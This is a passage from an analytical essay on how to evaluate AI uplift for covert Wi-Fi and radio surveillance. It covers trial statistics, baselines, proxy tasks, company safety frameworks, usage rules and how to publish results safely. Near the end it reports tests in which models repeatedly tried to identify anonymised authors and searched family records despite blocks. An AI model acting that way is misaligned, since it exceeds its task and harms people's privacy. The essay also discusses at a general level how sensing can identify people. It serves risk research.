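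If nobody succeeds without AI, the formula divides by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as infinite and call it a "novel-capability flag" that warrants the highest level of scrutiny. This makes sense if the task is impossible without AI, but a control group can also have no successes by chance. If 1% of beginners could do the task unaided, a group of 98 would have no successes 37% of the time. Even if the AI were useless, 23% of trials with two such groups would raise the flag, because they would have no successes without AI and at least one with it. No successes among 98 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so researchers should report that limit beside an infinite $U$.

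Readers also need to know whether a ratio compares success rates or odds. Zhang and colleagues report that beginners with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The confidence interval given with the 4.16 is for an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure instead of successes per attempt. In the flat trial, the odds ratio would be 3.9, although $U$ is 3.

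The value of $U$ depends on the test as well as the model. According to the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives an uplift of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire biological weapons. A later Anthropic report gives an uplift of 1.5 for the same model on the same kind of task.

### A fair comparison group

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining three things before a weapons-related trial starts: who counts as a non-expert, which weapons and stages of an attack the trial covers, and what result would count as material uplift over public tools such as internet search. It sets both a minimum and a maximum level of training for participants. A sensing trial might require participants to be able to run someone else's program but exclude anyone trained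 in radio engineering.

Their design also separates help with creating a plan from help with improving one. One group works without AI on the first day and revises its plan with AI on the second. Other groups work for only one day, with or without AI. In sensing, improvement may be the more realistic case, because a beginner can start from code that is already online. But people might improve on the second day simply because they had more time. Adding a group that revises its plan without AI would show how much of the improvement comes from the extra time.

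Keeping AI away from the comparison group is difficult. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and AI search summaries, yet 4 of the 76 people in that group later reported using AI occasionally. The treatment also changed, because participants with AI received two new models that came out during the trial.

In sensing trials, blocking chatbots doesn't fully remove AI's help from the comparison group. AI agents seem to have written much of RuView's code, so anyone who downloads it already benefits from AI. Banning such code would make the comparison group unrealistically weak. If the trial allows it, the baseline is realistic, but the trial measures only what an assistant adds now, not what AI has already contributed.

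Participants also know whether they have AI, which may affect how hard they try. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a small study in which five people tried to reproduce the computations in 20 research papers. They worked faster with AI agents and recovered better when they got stuck, but all five had also co-written the paper and may have wanted the study to succeed. The study could not check whether their reproductions were correct. That would be a serious gap in a sensing trial, because an AI agent can quickly produce a convincing display that has nothing to do with the room. In the flat trial, the coin tosses provide the right answers, and the person who marks the results doesn't need to know who had AI.

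*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects this statistical approach. After a trial run of a protocol with volunteers, it concludes that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies" and that researchers should describe in detail how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions can reveal effects that final success rates hide. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps and found that more people completed 21 of them with AI than without it. But descriptions can't show how many more people would succeed with AI, which estimates of risk depend on.

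### Marginal risk and the distance to harm

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. It is the basis of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), voluntary draft guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the US standards body NIST. The draft advises developers to compare a model with the tools that a malicious person already has, and to allow for obstacles such as a lack of physical resources. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, clarifying the importance of marginal risk was one of the main changes from the first draft.

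The draft also asks developers to consider how many malicious people there are and how much harm each could do. Put together, these considerations give roughly

$$\text{added harm} = N \times (p_{\text{with AI}} - p_{\text{without AI}}) \times \text{harm per success}$$

where $N$ is the number of people who try. The middle term is the gain in percentage points, which is why a trial should report it beside $U$. A trial can't supply $N$, and AI might increase that too by encouraging people who would otherwise not have tried.

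CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by Carter Musheno, describes marginal risk using a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a given person or group. The ladder is everything they can use to reach it, including money, skill, equipment and access. AI can add rungs, but the distance still left to the gate matters as much as the number of rungs added.

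For someone who wants to know when another person is at home, the distances might look like this:

| Who | Already has | AI could add | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account holder of a router with motion sensing | A finished product | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| Radio engineer next door | Skill and equipment | Speed | A way to check the results |
| Beginner next door | A laptop | Software and advice | Suitable equipment, a way to check the results |

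The beginner would probably have the highest $U$ but could still be the least likely to succeed. Improving one part of a task doesn't make up for what is missing in another, since better software can't show whether its own answers are right. Suppose the beginner has to get the software working and also find a way to check its answers. AI raises the chance of the first from 20% to 90%, while the chance of the second stays at 5%. If the two are independent, the chance of overall success rises from 1% to 4.5%. $U$ is 4.5 for both the software and the whole task, but the gain is 70 percentage points for the software and only 3.5 for the whole task.

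Many of the obstacles in sensing appear only after the code runs, so a test of the software alone would greatly exaggerate the danger. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice at large AI companies, distinguishes tests of a single bottleneck from simulations that cover most of a threat from beginning to end. Simulation is the better choice for sensing because it can include these later obstacles.

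### Comparing learned models with conventional processing

Uplift in sensing should be measured against the best conventional signal processing available. Both methods should analyse the same signals, so that evaluators don't credit machine learning with the effect of a better antenna. The test recordings should come from buildings that were not used in training, because accuracy often falls in a new building. Engineers should put as much effort into tuning the conventional method as the learned one. They should compare detection rates at the same false alarm rate, because making either detector more sensitive usually raises both rates.

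$U$ is a poor measure here. If conventional processing is right 90% of the time and a learned model 95%, $U$ is only 1.06, although the model makes half as many errors. Missed detections and false alarms per day would be more informative.

The test needs many buildings more than it needs many recordings. Recordings from one building share its walls, furniture and equipment, so the results from them tend to be alike. If $n$ recordings come in groups of $m$ per building, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same building, they are worth about

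$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent recordings. With $\rho = 0.2$, 2,000 recordings from 20 buildings are worth about 96, while 2,000 from 200 buildings are worth about 714. A dataset with only four rooms, such as MM-Fi, is therefore weak evidence about sensing uplift in other buildings, however many samples it contains.

### Do proxy tasks predict real use?

Sensing people in the test flat is a proxy task, a harmless task used to estimate performance on a harmful one. In biology, researchers may have to replace a dangerous organism with a safe one and hope that the same skills apply. A sensing proxy can match the harmful task much more closely, because radio waves behave the same way whether or not the occupants have consented.

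In the invented trial, the researchers supply and install the equipment, whereas a real intruder would have to do without their help. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that proxy tasks be at least as easy as the harmful task. If beginners with AI fail the easier version, they would probably fail the real one too. If they pass, researchers can make the test harder by removing the help one piece at a time.

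*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because better supporting software may bring the ability out. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the examples of one software flaw in an early test, but 71% on the first attempt once researchers gave it better tools. A sensing trial should therefore give participants the best agent software available, and its results would still need revisiting when that software improves.

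Vaccaro and colleagues want to check proxy tasks statistically. In their example, they describe each task with 18 numbers, including the expertise it needs and how easily others could detect it. A formula then uses the similarity of two tasks to calculate the probability that one is a valid proxy for the other. The idea is promising, but the example's numbers are only illustrative, and they give a 68% chance of validity even when the similarity is zero. The suggested standard is also low, because a proxy passes if its uplift has a correlation of 0.25 with uplift on the real task, which would explain only about 6% of the variation.

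Checking a proxy this way requires measurements of uplift on the real task, which researchers usually can't obtain safely. For sensing, they could approximate those measurements by testing whether the people who succeed in the prepared flat also succeed in other volunteers' homes without the extra help.

### Keeping up with new models

Trials are slow compared with AI development. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and the models they tested are now far behind the best available. A sensing trial with 98 people per group would be larger, though it might need only a few days of each person's time.

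AI companies often use a quicker method, which the Frontier Model Forum calls relative assessment. They compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model they have already judged safe. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using benchmark scores to predict $U$, and running a new trial only when the prediction exceeds a set limit. But few trials are available for learning how benchmark scores relate to $U$, and four of the nine tests in their review gave no figure for uplift.

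Benchmark scores may also be poor predictors of how much a model helps with physical work. The models in the trial by Hong and colleagues did well on biology benchmarks but made little difference to whether participants finished the laboratory tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A coding benchmark could overestimate help with radio sensing for the same reason.

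A cheaper approach would be to keep a few test flats equipped and run only the AI-alone condition on every important new model. This needs no volunteers apart from the occupants, and it still tests the AI on real signals in real rooms. Researchers could repeat the full trial whenever the AI's solo success rate rose sharply. They would also need to run occasional full trials at other times, because solo tests would miss improvements that appear only when people and AI work together.

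### Is a cheap camera the right baseline?

Someone who wants to know when a neighbour is out could watch for lights or point a cheap camera at the front door instead of using Wi-Fi. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that malicious people may already have tools that suit them better than an AI model does. If so, a trial that lets participants use only Wi-Fi overstates how much AI adds to surveillance.

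Suppose the beginners could use any method to find out when the flat was occupied, and 80% succeeded without AI and 82% with it. $U$ would be about 1.03, even if AI tripled their success with Wi-Fi. Both figures could be correct, because the first measures uplift across all methods and the second covers only Wi-Fi.

| Question | Test | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Does machine learning read the signal better? | A learned model in unseen buildings | Conventional processing of the same recordings |
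| Does an AI assistant help people build a radio sensor? | Beginners with AI | Beginners with search, papers and existing code |
| Does an AI assistant help people find out who is home? | Beginners with AI, using any method | Beginners without AI, using any method |

The last question is closest to marginal risk, but a camera is a fair baseline only if it can do the same job. A camera can't see through a wall or a closed curtain, and a neighbour might notice it. CSIS includes concealment among the changes that an evaluation should measure, so a fair comparison would test both methods under the same conditions, such as no entry to the home and no line of sight. Under those conditions, radio may have few cheap alternatives for detecting movement indoors.

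On a street or at a building's entrance, a camera is much harder to outperform. This is especially true for identification, because a photograph of someone's face is usually far easier to obtain than radio recordings of how they walk.

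## Should dangerous-capability evaluations cover surveillance?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has set a capability threshold for surveillance, although people linked to governments have already used Anthropic's Claude models for it. Anthropic deals with surveillance mainly through usage rules for customers. Radio sensing doesn't meet the criteria OpenAI uses to decide which dangers to track, mostly because its known harms are too small and simpler tools can often do the same job. These are good reasons not to add a threshold yet, but they don't justify skipping measurement altogether. The networks that interpret radio signals are so small that frontier developers, the companies building the most capable general models, have no reason to test them.

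### Thresholds, usage rules and refusal tests

A capability threshold describes what someone could do with a model. If a model reaches the threshold, its developer has committed to add safeguards or hold it back. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, which required stronger safeguards.

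A usage rule restricts what customers may do, and it applies equally to a company's weakest and strongest models. A refusal test sends a model a set of requests and counts how many it declines, as Hussain did with ChatGPT.

A model can look safe on a refusal test and dangerous on a capability test, or the reverse. A weak model that answered every question about building a Wi-Fi sensor, mostly incorrectly, would do badly on the refusal test but stay far below any sensible capability threshold. A strong model that refused every such question would pass the refusal test, yet someone who got around its refusals could learn a great deal. Capability tests therefore have to limit the effect of refusals, or they will measure how often the model refuses instead of what it can do.

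### What the current documents cover

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, describes capability thresholds as levels that "would pose severe risk and require new robust mitigations". Developers have listed only a few such risks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy and its research on social effects. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

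OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories, none of them surveillance. This may soon change, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was in preparation. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for legal requirements in California and the EU, but the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how the company defines the most serious risks.

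Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its critical capability levels to identify "the critical threats that warrant the most rigorous governance". Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, added tracked capability levels in some domains.

Two international documents have a similar emphasis. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess. It also requires them to look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which in EU law include privacy. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts writes for governments, gives privacy its own chapter but classes it as a systemic risk rather than a form of malicious use.

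| Document | Main dangers it singles out | Place of surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | No threshold |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Not a tracked category |
| Google, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research | No critical level |
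| EU code of practice | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Possible under fundamental rights |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026, on malicious use | Criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | No chapter of its own |

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026, addresses surveillance much more clearly. It prohibits tracking people without their consent by monitoring their location, biometrics or movements, whether live or from data collected earlier. It also bars customers from building or improving tools for such tracking. The policy does not mention Wi-Fi or radar, but using either to secretly track a neighbour through a wall would plainly break it.

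A home motion detector is a harder case. The policy allows "consumer apps where a user has opted in", but the app may also detect people who haven't opted in, such as a partner who doesn't know that router sensing is on. The general rule requires the target's consent, so the policy is better read as forbidding this use. However, the app's developer could not tell which households were violating it.

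### How sensing compares with OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists five criteria that a capability must meet to be tracked: its risk should be "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". Sensing clearly meets one of them. Whether it meets most of the others depends on whether the threat comes from a neighbour or a state.

A risk is plausible only if the AI's ability could believably lead to severe harm. Learning that a house is empty could believably lead to a burglary, but that is not severe harm in OpenAI's sense. A government that used thousands of routers to follow its opponents could do worse, but it would need error rates far below any that researchers have demonstrated. Linking 10,000 recordings to one another takes about 50 million comparisons, so even a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 5,000 false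 links. It is also unclear what a chatbot would contribute, because a government with that much control over routers could hire radio engineers.

Measurability is the criterion that sensing meets best. Researchers can test sensing directly in volunteers' homes, and few other dangerous capabilities are as easy to test safely. Nationwide surveillance is harder to measure because nobody can run a harmless trial of it, but researchers can test the capabilities it would depend on, such as recognising someone in an unfamiliar building.

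Severity is the biggest obstacle to including surveillance in dangerous-capability evaluations. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a burglary costs its victim $5,000, it would take 20 million burglaries to cause $100 billion in losses. Stalking can end in murder, but there is no evidence that radio sensing could add thousands of these murders.

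OpenAI's definition also leaves out much of what people fear from surveillance. A government that watched millions of people in their homes could stop them from meeting or organising without injuring many of them or doing measurable economic damage. Anyone who regards the loss of political freedom as a severe harm in itself will find the definition too narrow. That disagreement is about values, so better radio experiments won't settle it.

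OpenAI counts a risk as net new if existing tools could not produce the same outcome at the same scale or cost, or for the same kind of attacker. Motion detection does not meet this criterion, because home routers already offer it. Identification from BFI is newer, but the KIT team achieved it with a small specialised network rather than a frontier model. The best argument that surveillance meets the criterion concerns cost. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the price of an analyst's time has protected people more than secrecy has. If AI made that time nearly free, governments could watch many more people with methods they already have. This argument applies more to reading messages and matching accounts than to radio sensing, where the scarce resources are labelled recordings and equipment near the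 target.

The last criterion requires harm that is immediate or impossible to undo. Most harm from sensing builds up over weeks as an observer learns someone's routine, and it may stop when the target finds the device or moves away. Some of it can't be undone, though. People can't easily change the way they walk, so a leaked gait recording could identify someone for years, and a dissident imprisoned because of monitoring may stay in prison after the monitoring ends.

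Sensing therefore fails the criteria for inclusion mainly on severity and, for the inferences that work best, on novelty. That would change if a system could reliably identify strangers in buildings where it had never been trained, and an ordinary user could set it up with an AI's help.

### Adding a threshold

Supporters of a threshold could point to existing misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists surveillance among seven areas in which the company disrupted misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), the users included people linked to governments in Mali, China and Iran. One consultant to Mali's security authorities built a system, with Claude's help, for gathering data from mobile operators.

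These cases show that governments find the models useful, but they have no comparison group. Anthropic judges uplift by how much AI adds to an operation's speed, scale and depth, a judgment that relies on investigators' estimates of what the users could have done without it. The company also says it picked notable and novel cases, so they don't show how common such misuse is.

Anthropic has gone further and tested the underlying abilities. Its September 2026 tests covered three tasks that could help someone find a person, but none involved radio.

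| Task | Best result | Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate 6,000 photos, median error | 37 km | 385 km | 151 km for top players of a location-guessing game, on different images |
| Locate the homes of 1,697 people from a week of posts, median error | 20.1 km | 26.4 km | 727 km for always guessing New York |
| Link and classify invented accounts, about 37,000 words per case | 11 minutes | Time not given | About 2.5 hours for a person just to read them |

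A median error of 20 kilometres is too large to locate someone's home, but at least one of six models reliably placed each of 135 people, out of 1,697, within a kilometre of home. Anthropic attributed 23 of these results mostly to luck, leaving 112, or about 7% of the total. Each model alone may have found fewer, because that figure counts a success by any of the six.

The results help the case for a threshold by showing that a developer can measure surveillance abilities before anyone reports misuse. They also show a weakness in usage rules, which a company can enforce only on its own service. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it out of its developer's sight, so the last chance to add safeguards is before release.

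Even so, Anthropic has not added surveillance to its thresholds. The policy in force in December predates the tests. The company responded with classifiers, separate programs that check for misuse and block it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has adopted a threshold for radio sensing.

The hardest part of setting a surveillance threshold would be deciding where to put it. "Can help with Wi-Fi sensing" would cover almost every current chatbot, because they can all explain the principles. A useful threshold would have to specify the user, the inference, the building and the error rate. One version might require that beginners with the model identify a chosen person in an unfamiliar home much more often than beginners without it, while rejecting nearly all strangers. No published evidence suggests that a model is close to this, so developers would be paying to test for a capability that is still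 far off.

Safeguards are also expensive. Constantin estimated that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing. A threshold may also commit a company to less than the term suggests. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take itself from more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't promise to adopt the more ambitious ones on its own.

### Relying on usage rules and monitoring

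Anthropic's current practice is the clearest example of this approach. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the new policy draws on patterns of surveillance misuse that the company observed over the past year. OpenAI made a similar choice about persuasion in 2025, when it removed it from its Preparedness Framework and left it to usage restrictions and misuse investigations.

The main argument for usage rules is that they can depend on whether the person being sensed agreed. A capability test can't distinguish a fall alarm from a stalker's tool, because the same code can serve both. Surveillance also does its harm gradually, which gives investigators time. A company that discovers a surveillance project after a month can still close the account before most of the damage is done, whereas closing it that late would help little if the project were a biological weapon.

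Monitoring can also detect uses that no evaluator thought to test. The Mali system combined ordinary programming with access to phone data, so a test for unusual technical ability might have missed it.

How well AI companies' monitoring works for sensing depends on whether they can recognise the misuse. A government consultant who builds a tool to track named dissidents leaves plenty of clues in the conversation, but someone who wants help cleaning up a Wi-Fi signal leaves almost none. Nobody knows what share of surveillance projects the monitoring catches.

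Anthropic may also make exceptions to its rules by signing contracts with some governments that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the safeguards adequate. There are good reasons for this, since a rescue service may need to find people who can't give consent. But governments are also the customers most able to conduct large-scale surveillance, and the public may not learn which restrictions a contract has relaxed.

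### A watch list with triggers

The third option is to test sensing occasionally and agree in advance on what would justify doing more. This could fit under the research categories in OpenAI's 2025 framework, which cover abilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet all five criteria for tracking. Google's tracked capability levels might serve a similar purpose. Neither company has published a plan to use these categories or levels for radio sensing, so this too is only a possible position.

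A watch list works well for a danger that is easy to measure and currently limited by a few known obstacles. Each trigger on the list can correspond to one obstacle. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Trigger | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Beginners with AI get presence sensing to work in ordinary homes at least 20 percentage points more often than beginners without it | The nine tests in Vaccaro and colleagues' review covered hacking and weapons |
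| A system recognises people in a new building and wrongly matches fewer than 1 stranger in 10,000 | The pretrained network of Jiang and colleagues was 66% accurate in a new room, with 11 people and no strangers |
| An AI agent adapts a sensor to a new home without labelled recordings from it | CSI-Agent had at least one example per activity and still scored only 0.35 on new devices |
| A company or the police confirm that someone used AI to build a covert radio sensor | The Mali system used data from mobile operators |

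Each trigger would justify a different response. If beginners with AI did much better in a trial, chatbot developers would have reason to consider a threshold. If a small network became good at identifying strangers, a threshold for chatbots would do little, and encrypting BFI would matter more.

A watch list can easily become a substitute for action. If nobody runs the trial in the first row, its trigger can never be met, however dangerous the models become. The list needs someone to maintain it, a date for each test, and an agreed response when a trigger is met, such as a full trial within three months. Anthropic already publishes a risk report every three to six months that has to explain how it chooses which catastrophic threats to assess. Adding a short entry on surveillance to that report would take little work.

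On present evidence, a watch list combined with usage rules is the best of these options. Usage rules address the misuse that is already happening, and the watch list covers the possibility that sensing improves quickly. A threshold would add little until evaluators know what level of ability to set it at.

### Who could test small sensing models?

All three positions concern frontier developers, but most of the sensing uplift in published research comes from networks that those companies neither build nor sell. Rules based on computing power miss such networks by an enormous margin. A common estimate of the number of calculations needed to train a network is

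$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable values) and $D$ the number of pieces of data it processes. Suppose a network with 10 million parameters goes through the 1.3 million samples collected by Jiang and colleagues 100 times, and each sample consists of 100 pieces. Then $D$ is $1.3\times10^{10}$ and $C$ is about $8\times10^{17}$. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above $10^{25}$ calculations, roughly 13 million times as many. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's document on legal requirements, depends on such thresholds too.

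Lowering the limit wouldn't work, because a limit low enough to include this network would also include many harmless programs for sorting photographs or predicting the weather. Passing an evaluation also couldn't be a condition of release, as it can for a frontier model, because a student can train a sensing network on a single computer. Lawmakers, router makers and the public could still use an evaluation to learn which inferences have become reliable.

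University radio laboratories are well suited to run these tests because they have the equipment and expertise. The KIT team, for example, has already tested several older methods on one set of recordings. But a laboratory usually has few buildings to test in and can't compel a company to hand over its product.

Companies such as Origin can test in many real homes and have their own software, but they have a commercial reason to report high detection rates. The UK and US government AI institutes are more independent and know how to run trials with people, but they have worked mainly on frontier models, so they would need radio engineers.

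Face recognition offers a good model for cooperation. NIST, the US standards body, invites developers to submit their software, runs it on photographs that the developers never receive, and publishes the error rates. An equivalent for radio sensing could hold recordings from a few hundred consenting households and test every submitted system on them. It could also include strangers and report how errors vary between people, which the closed-set studies could not do.

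Participation in such a programme would be voluntary, so a firm selling covert equipment would probably stay away. Regulators could require tests of products that identify people, as European law already does for some biometric systems. If the creators of a published method don't submit a system, the testers could build it themselves. They would also need an AI institute's help to test whether a chatbot makes it easier for a beginner to build and use a small network.

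### Publishing the results safely

An evaluation of surveillance can cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent. Recordings from real homes show when people sleep and go out, and recordings of people walking may make it possible to identify them later. Todt and colleagues release BFId's data only to researchers who sign an agreement, but their paper openly reports the accuracy and conditions of each test.

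This protects the volunteers more than it hinders attackers. An attacker needs recordings of a person to recognise them, so recordings of students in Karlsruhe are of little use for finding a neighbour in another city. The data could help someone pretrain a network, but the benefit would probably be small, since combining 14 datasets did little for accuracy in new rooms. For the volunteers, though, a public release would be permanent. With a signed agreement, the laboratory at least knows who has the data, and recipients are answerable for misusing it.

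Under the agreement, other teams can check the 99.5% figure only if the laboratory accepts their request, and a journalist or a small privacy group may not qualify as a researcher. The agreement also can't stop a careless recipient from losing the files. An organisation can avoid much of this problem by running other people's software on its private data, as NIST does. The recordings then never leave the building, but outsiders have to trust the organisation.

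Evaluators can usually publish the task, the number of homes and people, the error rates and the baseline without making surveillance much easier. Trained identification networks, recordings and the detailed steps by which an AI agent succeeded are riskier to publish, and most readers don't need them to judge the result. Evaluators should say when they withhold something. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction in its risk reports and aims to give a brief reason, and sensing studies would do well to follow the same rule. If a test finds a weakness in a particular router, evaluators should tell the manufacturer before publishing it. However, unencrypted BFI is part of the Wi-Fi standard, so no single company can fix it.

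Consent also matters during the test. For its test on posts, Anthropic used a public collection of tweets from 2010 with names removed. The models still regularly tried to identify the writers. In one case, two of them searched surname or family records after a user mentioned a grandmother's surname in a memorial post. The company had blocked searches that contained a user's pseudonym or text copied from a post. It believes its restrictions may have lowered scores, but it is cautious about removing them to find out. A sensing trial can avoid part of this dilemma by recruiting people who agree to let researchers try to identify them. Everyone in the home would have to agree, as would any neighbours whose movements the equipment might pick up through the wall.
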